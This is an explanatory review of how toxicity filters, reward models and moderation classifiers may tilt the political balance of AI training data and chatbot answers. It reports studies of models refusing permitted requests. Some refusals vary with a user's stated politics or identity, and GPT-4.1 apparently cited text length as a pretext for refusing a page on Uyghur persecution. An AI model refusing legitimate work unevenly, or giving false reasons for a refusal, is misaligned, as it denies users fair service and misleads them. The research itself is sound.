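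A filter that removed only right-leaning documents would have to remove about 22% of them to raise Dolma 3's left-to-right ratio to RefinedWeb's 2.27. In the experiment by Welbl and colleagues, only 0.6% of C4's documents had a Perspective score of 0.5 or more. A filter that removed 0.6% of all documents would have this effect only if it removed right-leaning ones at more than 35 times that rate and removed no left-leaning ones.

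A blocklist could remove 22% of one kind of text. C4's blocklist removed nearly 8% of all pages and a much larger share of those in African American English. But there is no evidence that it removed close to 22% of right-leaning pages.

Measured flag rates also suggest a small overall shift. In the study of election posts on X, OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged 21.4% of right-leaning posts and 18.9% of left-leaning ones. A filter that removed text from Dolma 3 at those rates would raise the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text to only 1.83. Most web pages are less heated than election posts, so a real filter would probably remove less from both sides.

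The balance on a single issue could change much more. On immigration, the endpoint flagged 36.8% of right-leaning posts and 18.5% of left-leaning ones. If a filter removed posts at those rates from a corpus with 1,000 posts from each side, 632 right-leaning and 815 left-leaning posts would remain, or about 1.29 left-leaning posts for every right-leaning one. Some of the removed posts would be abusive, so the loss of civil arguments would be smaller. A test of a model's overall politics could miss a change confined to one issue.

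### A filter could also push the other way

A toxicity filter may remove more left-leaning than right-leaning text, because left-leaning documents are likely to contain the identity terms that classifiers over-flag. Ceron and colleagues found that the topics specific to left-leaning documents included the rights of racial and LGBTQ minorities, gender equality, and the media representation of women and people of colour.

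In their audit, Stranisci and colleagues present one sentence as an example of writing that automated systems flagged but human annotators would have kept. In it, a critic picks out a film's most compelling characters, including a drag queen apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera. A filter that removed many sentences like this would reduce the amount of sympathetic writing about gay and transgender people in a model's training data.

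If the invented rates were reversed, so that the filter removed 5% of left-leaning documents and 3% of right-leaning ones, Dolma 3's ratio would fall from 1.77 to 1.74.

In the same corpora, right-leaning documents also covered topics that a filter might flag, including gun laws, law enforcement and legal issues around abortion. In the study of television transcripts, "gun", "police" and "abortion" were among the inoffensive words that raised Perspective's scores. The direction of any political shift may therefore depend on the filter. A blocklist made up mostly of sexual words may remove more writing about LGBTQ people, while a classifier that reacts to words for violence may remove more writing about crime.

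We can't infer a document's politics from the group it mentions. Opponents of transgender rights also write about transgender people, and an article attacking transgender people may be more likely to trigger a filter than one defending them. Removing hostile articles could make the remaining text more favourable to transgender people, even if the filter also removed some sympathetic ones by mistake. To find the net effect, researchers would have to label each removed document's position as well as the groups it mentions.

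### Corpora with different filters lean the same way

If filtering were the main source of the left lean, corpora with different filters should differ in their politics. Ceron and colleagues tested this by having a language model judge whether each document supported or opposed eight broad policies, such as restricting migration and expanding social welfare. They then calculated a stance for each corpus and policy:

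Stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

If 300 documents support a policy and 100 oppose it, the stance is 0.5. The four pretraining corpora leaned the same way on every policy, and the average correlation between their stances was 0.96. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which the researchers describe as the least curated, also had the highest ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents. This is the opposite of what we'd expect if heavier curation had produced the lean.

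The more likely explanation is that the corpora share sources. They all draw mainly on English text, much of it from the web, and none started with an equal number of left-leaning and right-leaning documents. But the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of filtering, because the corpora also differ in age and in the sites they include, and curation involves much more than removing toxic text. OLMo's developers are known to have used a toxicity filter at least once, since the FastText classifier that Stranisci and colleagues audited came with the recipe for the original Dolma corpus.

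The 0.96 correlation would also miss any shift that affected every policy equally. If a filter had moved a corpus's stance 0.1 to the left on all eight policies, the correlation would be unchanged, provided the policies were all coded in the same political direction. The corpora do differ in how strongly they lean. On free-market economics and international cooperation, for example, both The Pile and RefinedWeb differed significantly from both of OLMo 3's pretraining corpora.

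The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents can also differ a lot between corpora from the same developer. In the corpus used to pretrain OLMo 2, the previous version of the model, Ceron and colleagues labelled 12,790 documents left-leaning and 4,644 right-leaning, a ratio of 2.75, compared with 1.77 for Dolma 3. It isn't clear whether they used the same labelling models for both corpora, so part of the difference may come from the measurement. If the difference is real, a developer's choices about training text can change the ratio considerably, but there is no evidence linking this change to toxicity filtering.

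### Training on partisan text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, directly tested whether political text changes a model. They collected six corpora of similar size, with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from Reddit and news sites. They then continued pretraining two existing models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each corpus.

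The researchers measured each model's politics with the 62 statements of the political compass test, an online questionnaire. RoBERTa fills in missing words, so they gave it each statement followed by a sentence such as "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose". They had GPT-2 write a reply to each statement and used another model to classify whether the reply agreed with the statement. The answers gave a social score and an economic score, each from −10 (most liberal or left-wing) to 10 (most conservative or right-wing).

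Left-leaning Reddit posts caused the largest shift, moving RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were small. On average, the Reddit corpora changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.61, while the news corpora changed its social score by 0.64 and its economic score by 0.90. Using more text and repeating it more often did not push the model to either extreme.

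Critics of the questionnaire object to its vague statements and unclear scoring, and the models' answers were only moderately stable when the researchers reworded the prompts. But training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models' answers toward that side, which is good evidence that a model's political answers can depend on its training text.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about filters. All the added text came from one side, and the models were trained on it last. In the invented example above, the filter changed the left-leaning share of partisan documents by half a percentage point, and those documents made up only 6% of the sample. If the effect on a model is roughly proportional to the change in its training text, the resulting shift in its politics would be hard to distinguish from the effect of rewording a question.

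Before training, Feng and colleagues also ran a hate speech classifier over their corpora and removed posts it flagged as potentially hateful. Training on the remaining right-leaning text still generally moved models to the right, so a hate filter can leave a political viewpoint well represented in a corpus. The researchers did not train models on the unfiltered text, so we can't tell whether the filter weakened the effect.

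### How the models then detected hate

The researchers next trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. They conclude that left-leaning models were better at detecting hate against groups such as Black and LGBTQ people, while right-leaning models were better at detecting hate against men and white people. The differences were small, usually under two percentage points on the paper's main performance measure.

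Their figures for precision and recall give a different picture. This table compares the models trained on Reddit:

| Target of the hate | Precision, left-leaning model | Precision, right-leaning model | Recall, left-leaning model | Recall, right-leaning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 80.8% | 76.4% | 87.0% | 87.4% |
| Muslims | 80.9% | 77.8% | 86.5% | 89.4% |
| LGBTQ+ people | 81.1% | 77.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
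| White people | 75.6% | 82.1% | 75.9% | 73.0% |
| Men | 78.6% | 73.3% | 73.9% | 71.5% |

The right-leaning model caught about as much hate against Black and LGBTQ+ people as the left-leaning one, and more against Muslims, but more of its flags were wrong. The left-leaning model's flags were less reliable for white people. Contrary to the general conclusion, it caught more hate against men, and its flags for them were more reliable. The models trained on news did fit that conclusion for men.

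This suggests a possible feedback loop. Developers often build toxicity classifiers on pretrained language models, so a political lean in one model's training text could affect which harmless text a classifier flags and therefore removes from the next training corpus. The experiment supports the link between training text and flagging, but nobody has measured the rest of the loop.

Existing models might be enough to test the effect of filtering directly. Welbl and colleagues and Longpre and colleagues each trained models on differently filtered versions of the same text. Asking those models political questions would show whether filtering had changed their answers, but neither team reported doing this. The comparison would again need a model trained on a random sample of the same size as the filtered text.

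### Why a correlation of 0.88 doesn't settle the matter

Ordinary models also seem to reflect their training text. Ceron and colleagues asked the three models about 239 policy statements from voting guides in seven European countries. They varied the wording and collected 2,160 answers per statement, then compared each model's stances on the eight policies with those of its training text:

| Model | Training text | Correlation |
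|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, before post-training | Dolma 3 | 0.92 |
| OLMo 3, before post-training | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 |
| OLMo 3, after training on example answers | Example answers | 0.96 |
| OLMo 3, after training on pairs of answers | Pairs of answers | 0.93 |
| OLMo 3, final version | Pairs of answers | 0.93 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 |

The correlations average 0.88, but each is imprecise because it rests on only eight policies. For Falcon 2, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's correlation is not statistically significant, partly because many of its answers were invalid.

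The corpora are also so similar that a high correlation with one doesn't show that a model learned its politics from that corpus in particular. RefinedWeb's stances correlate at 0.956 with Dolma 3's, so Falcon 2's correlation with Dolma 3 must be at least 0.70 and could be as high as 0.98. The researchers say their results are "associative rather than causal" and don't establish that changing the text would change the model proportionally.

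### What post-training adds

Users talk to models that have been through post-training, which could strengthen, hide or reverse any political lean from pretraining. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's stances leaned in the same direction before and after post-training, which suggests that the lean was already there after pretraining. But the post-training examples leaned the same way, so the study doesn't show whether balanced examples would have removed it.

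Other research suggests that developers can change a model's politics during post-training. Ceron and colleagues cite studies that moved models slightly away from left-leaning answers. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which models leaned further right before fine-tuning than after it. Post-training could therefore outweigh a small shift caused by a pretraining filter.

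The strong lean in OLMo 3's post-training examples may come partly from text the developers added. Common topics in the example answers included stereotypes, diversity and inclusive language, with keywords such as "request", "harmful" and "respect". Some of these answers are probably refusals of offensive requests that explain why stereotypes do harm. The labelling models had instructions to treat social justice as a progressive position, so they could easily have labelled such replies left-leaning. If so, the developers' safety work contributed to the ratio of 6.28 without removing any right-leaning text.

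Filtering these examples could have a larger effect than filtering a web crawl, because a few mistakes can remove much of one side's text. The sample of example answers contained only 523 right-leaning documents. If a filter wrongly removed 100 of them and nothing else, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would rise from about 6.3 to 7.8. The same removal from the much larger Dolma 3 sample would raise its ratio only from 1.77 to 1.79. No study has measured what toxicity filters remove from either side at this stage.

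### Can training for truth make a model lean left?

Fulay and colleagues tested whether training for truthfulness, which, like toxicity filtering, isn't meant to be political, could still produce a political lean. They studied reward models, which score possible answers during post-training so that a language model learns to produce answers that score highly.

The researchers first tested three existing reward models trained on human preferences, and all three gave higher average scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning ones. To remove the influence of people's preferences, they then trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used Pythia models of three sizes and four datasets: scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and simple facts written by language models.

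Political text made up less than 1% of three of the datasets and about 2% of the fourth. The researchers removed the political items they found, then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset. Larger models usually leaned further left.

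The lean depended on the topic. By our calculation from the paper's regression results, left-leaning statements scored higher on average on labour unions (by 0.23 points of reward, their largest advantage), LGBTQ+ rights (0.12) and immigration (0.10). Right-leaning statements scored higher on the death penalty (0.15) and slightly higher on taxation (0.03).

One possible explanation is style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words like "not", a model could learn to penalise both. Fulay and colleagues checked this with a much simpler model that used only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the facts written by language models, but its results on the other three datasets had no clear relationship to the reward models' results.

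The pairs of political statements could also be responsible. GPT-3.5 wrote both sides and may have expressed left-leaning positions more naturally or accurately. On topics such as climate change, a left-leaning statement may also score higher because it agrees better with the scientific evidence, which would be harder to call a bias.

The lean may also have existed before the truthfulness training. Pythia's pretraining corpus, The Pile, had the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text of the four that Ceron and colleagues examined. Training Pythia reward models to prefer something unrelated to truth or politics, such as shorter sentences, would help test this. If those models also favoured left-leaning statements, the lean probably came from pretraining or from the way GPT-3.5 wrote the statements, not from learning to prefer the truth.

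## How does screening prompts and answers affect what users can say and read?

A company can change which political questions its chatbot answers without changing the model, by using a classifier to block some prompts or answers. Audits have found that these classifiers too often flag harmless text about some groups, especially non-Christian religions, and that many of the online comments they wrongly flag mention politics. None of the audits shows that the classifiers block civil opinions from one political side more often than from the other.

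### From the prompt to the answer

A fully screened chatbot works in four steps:

1. A classifier checks the user's prompt.
2. If the prompt passes, the model writes an answer.
3. A classifier checks the answer, sometimes together with the prompt.
4. The product shows the answer, hides it or replaces it with a standard message.

Screening prompts limits what users can say to the model, and screening answers limits what they can read. *Llama Guard* (2023), Meta's paper on its guard model, explains that developers need to screen answers because a model may write something inappropriate itself or respond badly to an offensive message.

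Products can arrange these steps differently. *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues, 2024) reports that in late 2023, ChatGPT wrote an answer even if the prompt had been flagged. Once the answer was complete, the website left it alone, highlighted it in orange with a warning, or removed it and showed a red notice. The website treated the prompt and the answer separately, so it could remove either one.

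Even low error rates add up over a conversation. Suppose a model answers supporters and opponents of immigration equally well, but the screen wrongly blocks 2% of one side's messages and the model's answers to them, and 1% of the other's. If the mistakes are independent, the first side has a 33% chance of at least one block in ten exchanges, and the second side has an 18% chance.

### Television scripts in 2023

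Mahomed and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT's screen would allow ordinary popular culture. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write scripts from plot summaries of 1,392 episodes of 100 popular American television shows, then ran the results through OpenAI's moderation endpoint. They also tested 81 real scripts from the same shows.

The endpoint flagged 69% of the real scripts, 18.6% of GPT-3.5's scripts and 17.2% of GPT-4's. Violence was the main reason. It flagged half of the real scripts even for shows rated TV-PG, which American broadcasters consider unsuitable only for younger children.

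Length may explain much of the gap in flagging between real and generated scripts, because a longer script has more scenes that could trigger a flag. The real scripts averaged 11,728 words, while the prompt the researchers chose produced scripts of about 576 words in a trial.

Mahomed and colleagues also compared episodes about different groups, but for most groups they had too few episodes to draw conclusions. Their study is therefore evidence that the endpoint over-flagged fictional violence, but not that it treated groups unevenly. OpenAI has since replaced the version they tested.

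The same problem could affect therapy clients, who have more at stake than a script and may need to talk about subjects that a screen would block. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma on real therapy sessions in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*.

### Was it the classifier or the model?

A user who gets no answer often can't tell what blocked it. One comedian interviewed for *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) said that a chatbot wouldn't write dark jokes because "it sort of thought I was going to commit suicide". A classifier could have flagged the request as self-harm, or the model could have learned to refuse such requests. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) points out that companies rarely disclose which of these methods they use.

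An outsider can learn more by sending the same text to the classifier and the model separately. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) gave 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues to OpenAI's endpoint and asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat each page. They chose Wikipedia for its neutral tone, so a refusal was more likely to be a response to the subject than to the writing.

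The table shows the share of pages each system flagged or refused. The second column covers 20 topics heavily censored on the Chinese web, such as freedom of speech in China.

| System | All pages | Topics censored in China |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |

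DeepSeek's results look like political censorship, which is unsurprising since Chinese law requires AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". OpenAI's endpoint also flagged these topics more than any others, but probably because articles about persecution or rebellion describe a lot of violence, the category that accounted for 81.5% of all its flags. It even flagged a page about Joe Biden's family that described the car crash that killed his first wife and daughter.

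GPT-4.1 appears to refuse three times as often as GPT-5, but 69.8% of its refusals mentioned the length of the text, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, both models would have a refusal rate of about 1.2%. Dai and colleagues doubt that length was always the real reason. GPT-4.1 said a page on the persecution of Uyghurs was too long to repeat, but it repeated longer pages more than 380 times in their data.

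The form of a refusal can hint at what produced it. GPT-5 sometimes explained why it wouldn't repeat a page, and at other times the service returned an error code that OpenAI's documentation didn't mention. A fixed error message suggests a separate filter. If so, some of what the study counts as GPT-5's refusals may not have come from the model.

Testing the model and the moderation endpoint separately can also show which one has changed. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while the endpoint's flag rate for Israel-related pages did not increase. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have changed its policy in response to outside pressure. But they started with only ten pages per topic, so the rise amounts to about four pages, and they have no direct evidence of what caused it.

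They checked a similar rise in refusals about abortion more thoroughly by sending some requests 100 times. GPT-4.1 never fully repeated the page "Abortion", and it refused to repeat the page "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it had not refused that page in the regular tests. A single run can therefore give a misleading picture of which side's subjects a model avoids.

### Refusals that depend on who is asking

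A classifier that checks only the latest prompt gives identical prompts the same result, whoever sends them. The AI model that answers uses the whole conversation, so its refusals can depend on what users have said about themselves.

Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 by starting each conversation with a short biography of an imaginary user and then making a sensitive request. When the user was conservative, the model refused 44% of requests for conservative arguments or policies and 68% of requests for liberal ones. When the user was liberal, it refused 76% of the conservative requests and 40% of the liberal ones.

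The model was therefore much more likely to refuse requests for views the user seemed to oppose. Averaged over the two kinds of user, it refused 60% of conservative requests and 54% of liberal ones. This gap is much smaller, and it could also arise if the conservative requests were more extreme.

Even when users didn't state their politics, the model treated younger, female and Black users more like liberals, and fans of American football teams with conservative fan bases more like conservatives. For requests about illegal or restricted information, stated politics made no significant difference, but the model refused women more often than men and Asian Americans more often than other ethnic groups.

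These refusals probably came from the chat model, not a separate screen. Li and colleagues used OpenAI's service for developers, which, according to Mahomed and colleagues, returned the model's output at the time even if it broke the content policy. But a guard model that reads the whole conversation could also respond to a user's identity, so refusals that vary between users don't by themselves prove the chat model is responsible.

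The refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because the researchers kept only requests that GPT-3.5 sometimes refused. They also counted changes of subject as refusals. Real users might get different results, because ChatGPT wrote the biographies, there were only five for each identity, and many were stereotyped.

### Whose harmless text do the classifiers flag?

In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) tested five services on harmless text related to nine groups. The services were Perspective, Google's moderation service, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Llama Guard, and Claude with a moderation prompt that Anthropic had published.

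The researchers used about 544,000 comments, tweets and other short texts from four datasets. They also used about 24,000 longer texts from OpenAI's moderation dataset and from summaries of films and television episodes. They counted a summary as harmless if the film or episode was rated suitable for teenagers.

Their measure for each group was:

Speech suppression = false positive rate for text about the group / false positive rate for all text

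A value of 2 means that a service flags harmless text about the group twice as often as harmless text in general. For Google and Perspective, which return scores, they divided the group's median score by the overall median. The table shows the group with the highest value for each service:

| Service | Short texts | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's endpoint | Non-Christian religions (2.19) | Men (5.05) |
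| Llama Guard | White people (2.33) | Non-Christian religions (2.35) |
| Claude | White people (1.97) | Men (2.96) |
| Google | Non-Christian religions (1.20) | Non-Christian religions (3.58) |
| Perspective | LGBT people (1.58) | Men (1.22) |

The groups mentioned in the most heavily flagged text include men and white people, so the services didn't over-flag only text about minorities. Perspective treated groups the most evenly, perhaps because its developer, Jigsaw, had worked on the problem for years.

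A high ratio can occur with a low overall error rate. OpenAI's endpoint flagged only about 3% of harmless longer texts, so its ratio of 5.05 for texts about men means it flagged about 15% of those. The figures for Claude on short texts contain a mistake or describe different sets of texts, because an overall false positive rate of 0.6 and a ratio of 1.97 would mean it flagged 118% of harmless texts about white people.

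The results for men may also depend on where the texts came from. Nearly half of the longer texts about men (384 of 784) were from OpenAI's dataset, compared with 117 of the 1,583 about LGBT people. If the services made more mistakes on that dataset than on plot summaries, the ratio for men would be higher even if the services treated every group alike.

Google's 3.58 is even less reliable as a sign of bias. The researchers used the highest score from any of Google's categories, and "Religion & Belief" was the category that flagged the texts about non-Christian religions. Google's service may only have recognised the topic, which is the same fault suspected earlier in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues.

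The finding about non-Christian religions is still the strongest, because it appeared in all five services after the researchers adjusted for text length, slurs and type of dataset. By our calculation from their regression, text about these religions had about three times the normal odds of being falsely flagged by OpenAI's endpoint, four times by Claude and five times by Llama Guard. For text about Christians, the odds were about 25% higher than normal on OpenAI's endpoint but lower than normal on the other two.

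Proebsting and colleagues also read 50 wrongly flagged or high-scoring short texts from each service. Politics came up in 42 of OpenAI's, 35 of Claude's, 26 of Llama Guard's, 25 of Google's and 6 of Perspective's. These counts may be the best evidence that screening affects political discussion, but they don't show how much. Any mention of a political figure or ideology counted, and the researchers don't report how many of the harmless texts that passed were also political. They also didn't record which political side the flagged texts took.

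*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) compared OpenAI's endpoint, Google's service, Clarifai's service and Perspective. OpenAI's endpoint was the least even across groups, and Google's service was the most even. In all four, the largest gaps were between sexual orientations, and these exceeded the gaps between left-leaning and right-leaning Reddit comments.

This seems to contradict Hartmann and colleagues, who found OpenAI's endpoint the least uneven of five services. But Hartmann and colleagues swapped group names in the same sentences, while one of Achara and Chhabra's two measures compares the share of each group's comments that a service flags, whether or not the comments are harmful. Real comments that mention gay people are more often toxic, so even a perfect classifier would look uneven on that measure. A service can also look even by flagging nearly everything, and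 Google's flagged the most. The results also depend on the 0.5 threshold and on a version of OpenAI's model that has since been replaced.

### What developers test

Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published evaluations of political bias in their chatbots. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) defines bias and measures five forms of it. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* lists these as dismissing a user's view, amplifying it, stating personal opinions, covering one side more fully, and unnecessarily avoiding political questions.

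To measure political even-handedness, Anthropic gives models pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives and compares the answers. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The evaluation also counts refusals, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

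These measures all concern the answers, and none is a separate flag rate for a classifier. If the developers tested the whole product, a block by the classifier would look like a refusal by the model, and if they tested only the model, they would miss the block. They could run the same paired requests and answers through the classifier and publish the flag rate for each political side.

A developer can't use OpenAI's accuracy figures for its moderation endpoint, or its general warning about bias, to work out how often the endpoint flags harmless text about a particular group or from one political side.

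Alibaba's Qwen3Guard model has a category for politically sensitive topics, which its documentation defines as the deliberate creation or spread of demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures, when it could deceive the public or cause harm. By that definition, political opinions fall outside the category.

Qwen3Guard can't look up evidence for a claim, so it has to rely on what it learned in training about which claims are false. Governments and historians may disagree about some of those claims. Running Dai and colleagues' Wikipedia pages through Qwen3Guard would show whether it flags accurate text about subjects that are censored in China. Testing for a left or right slant would require matched claims about both sides, some true and some false.

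## Can the unevenness be reduced, and at what cost?

Some developers have made their classifiers less uneven, but most remedies either let more hateful text through or require personal information about writers and annotators. Developers designed these remedies mainly to reduce uneven treatment of identity terms and dialects, and none of the experiments below measures whether a remedy makes a classifier treat political viewpoints more evenly.

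### Adding harmless examples

If a classifier over-flags "gay" because most of its training comments containing the word are abusive, a developer can add harmless examples that contain it. Dixon and colleagues took theirs from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless, so nobody had to label them. They added only 4,620 examples to the original 127,820, according to slides published by Data Council. We calculate from the word counts given earlier that "gay" alone would need about 3,200 harmless examples to lower the toxic share of its comments from 58% to the average of about 10%.

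Jigsaw's later corrections to Perspective made harmless mentions of gay people much less likely to be scored as more toxic than real abuse, but mainly in short comments. Adding examples of harmless mentions also helps only the groups on the developer's list. And when the examples come from Wikipedia articles, which don't read like online arguments, a classifier could learn that "gay" is harmless in an encyclopaedia and still treat it as toxic in a chat.

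Another approach is to write training examples in pairs, one harmful and one harmless, with similar wording. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes pairing "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the guard model wouldn't treat "make" as a sign of danger. Developers can do the same with group names, but only for the groups they think to include.

Automated debiasing is meant to work without such a list. A developer can train a simple model that sees only individual words, find the examples it labels easily, and give those examples less weight when training the real classifier, which should make the classifier rely more on context. This works better for swear words and group names than for dialects, whose features are spread over many spellings and grammatical forms. It also can't correct wrong labels, so if annotators marked a friendly greeting as offensive,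 the classifier still learns from their mistake.

Some automated methods also estimate how subjective a comment is, on the theory that a group name in a factual sentence is probably harmless. This could reduce over-flagging of sentences like "A Muslim is someone who follows Islam" but increase it for opinions like "I think we should admit fewer immigrants". A fix for identity terms could therefore shift over-flagging from descriptions of groups to arguments about them.

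### Changing what annotators know and how developers use their labels

When Sap and colleagues told annotators a tweet's likely dialect, the share of African American English tweets they rated as offensive to someone fell by about a fifth. The experiment measured labels, not the mistakes of a classifier trained on them. It also had no agreed set of correct labels to compare them with, so it can't show whether annotators began to excuse some real abuse.

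Hartmann and colleagues want future classifiers to receive this kind of context too, including who is speaking, who the target is and what was said before. A classifier could then tell a reclaimed slur from an attack. But the service would have to handle personal data about people who are often already targets of abuse, which the researchers acknowledge is a serious constraint.

A developer can also model groups of annotators separately instead of merging their labels. Suppose equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans rate two comments. The first offends half the raters from each party, while the second offends 90% of the Democrats and 10% of the Republicans. Both comments offend 50% of raters overall, but separate models of each party's judgements, like those Pofcher and colleagues trained, could tell them apart.

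The developer would still have to decide whether to flag the second comment. If the developer flags text only when both models classify it as offensive, the comment would get through, although nearly every Democrat found it offensive. If one model is enough, either party's judgments alone could get text flagged. Separate models also need enough labels from each party, so they cost more to train, and the developer has to ask annotators about their politics.

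### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold is the cheapest remedy, because it requires no retraining. Here is an invented example with 1,000 harmless and 200 hateful sentences about one group:

| | Old threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless sentences flagged | 120 (12%) | 40 (4%) |
| Hateful sentences caught | 160 (80%) | 130 (65%) |
| Hateful sentences missed | 40 (20%) | 70 (35%) |
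| Share of flags that are correct | 57% | 76% |

The change spares 80 harmless sentences and lets 30 more hateful ones through. To decide whether such a trade is worthwhile, Hu uses this formula:

Cost = (1 − share harmful) × false positive rate + share harmful × weight × false negative rate

The weight is how many times worse it is to miss a harmful text than to flag a harmless one. In the example, the higher threshold is better if the weight is below about 2.7 (80 divided by 30). If there were only 20 hateful sentences for every 1,000 harmless ones, the same change would let three more hateful sentences through, and the higher threshold would be better for any weight below about 27. A threshold chosen on a benchmark where half the sentences are hateful may therefore be far too strict for an ordinary website.

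The developer could raise the threshold for flagging text about one group alone, so that its false positive rate falls to another group's 4%. But if the classifier misses half of the hate against that other group, this makes the two groups more equal only by catching less of the hate against the first, without improving protection for the second.

Group-specific thresholds also require software that recognises which group a text is about, and a rule for texts that mention several. A user who learned the rule could add a group's name to an insult to get the more lenient threshold. The company would have to defend openly applying different standards to different groups, which supporters of equal treatment reject in principle.

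To adjust thresholds for political viewpoints, the developer would need to detect each writer's position and know how much of the gap in flag rates came from mistakes. If one side really was ruder, equalising the flag rates would hold that side to a looser standard.

### Human reviewers and newer moderators

People can check the texts a model is least sure about. Gemma-2-9B's error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4% when Hu set aside the half of the texts on which it was least confident. OLMo-2-7B's error rate was still 24.7% after the same step, because its confidence did not reliably indicate when it was wrong. Reviewers would have to read half of the texts, and they would never see a harmless sentence that the model confidently flagged because it contained "gay".

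Correcting a model's overconfidence is not enough either. Hu rescaled the models' confidence, which cut their calibration error by a factor of three to six but did not change which texts they flagged.

Training a model to reason before it answers may help more. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless texts, while a version trained to reason flagged 17% but missed 21% of harmful texts, up from 8%. Guard models have a similar tradeoff. On average, they flagged less harmless text than the general-purpose models, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful texts. Hu did not break these results down by group, so a model could make fewer mistakes overall and still make most of them about the same people.

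If a guard model accepts a custom policy, a developer can try to reduce the unevenness by adding a sentence to that policy, such as one saying that harmless mentions of a group and civil opinions about immigration are allowed. This needs no new labels, but it works only if the model follows the instruction. The developer also has to keep every version of the wording so that others can repeat an audit.

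### A third label for contested text

Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label between "safe" and "unsafe" for texts whose harmfulness depends on the context or might be judged differently in different applications. A developer can treat these texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

The Qwen Team compared versions of its 4-billion-parameter model with and without the label on seven sets of prompts. The table shows F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. We calculated the averages.

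| Prompts | No third label | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Average of all seven sets | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

The label would raise the average on prompts substantially, to 89.4, if the developer picked the right mode for each set. Using either mode for every set makes the average slightly lower than it is without the label, so the benefit comes from matching the developer's policy rather than from judging prompts more accurately in general. On the model's answers, strict mode raised the average by about one point.

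The choice of mode can matter especially for political text. On the team's own Chinese set of 1,412 prompts about politically sensitive topics, the largest model's F1 fell from 88.6 in strict mode to 72.3 in loose mode. Loose mode can only remove flags, so the model must have given the label "controversial" to many prompts that its developers considered harmful. A company that switches modes could change which political prompts its users can send.

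The "controversial" label marks texts that a strict and a loose model classified differently, which doesn't show that people disagree about them. The team split its training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half of the data. The report gives conflicting accounts of which mix of examples made a model stricter. The label can miss a sentence that divides Democrats and Republicans, or mark one that divides nobody.

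A developer could instead call a text contested when most annotators from one party would flag it and most from another would not. A website could leave such text up, and a developer could keep it in a training corpus. But this rule would also protect some real abuse that one party tolerates. In the study by Sap and colleagues, for instance, conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less offensive on average than liberals did.

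The third label, "controversial," also affects how to read audits. Stranisci and colleagues counted it as unsafe in their main results, so the gap they found between Qwen3Guard's flag rates for mentions of transgender and cisgender people applies to strict mode. Loose mode would flag fewer of both, and the gap could be larger or smaller.

### Why political unevenness may remain

A drop in false flags on identity terms isn't evidence that a classifier is politically balanced. Suppose, using invented figures, that a classifier flags 6% of civil arguments for less immigration and 3% of civil arguments for more. Both sides use the word "immigrants", so if a developer teaches the classifier that the word is harmless, the rates might fall to 4% and 1%. The gap would still be three percentage points, perhaps because arguments for less immigration more often include "illegal" or "deport".

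To find out whether a remedy helps, a developer should run a political test set before and after the change. The matched civil and rude statements described earlier could form its core. The set should cover issues that involve group names, such as immigration, and issues that mostly don't, such as taxes. It should also include each side's usual vocabulary and keep the tone the same within each pair.

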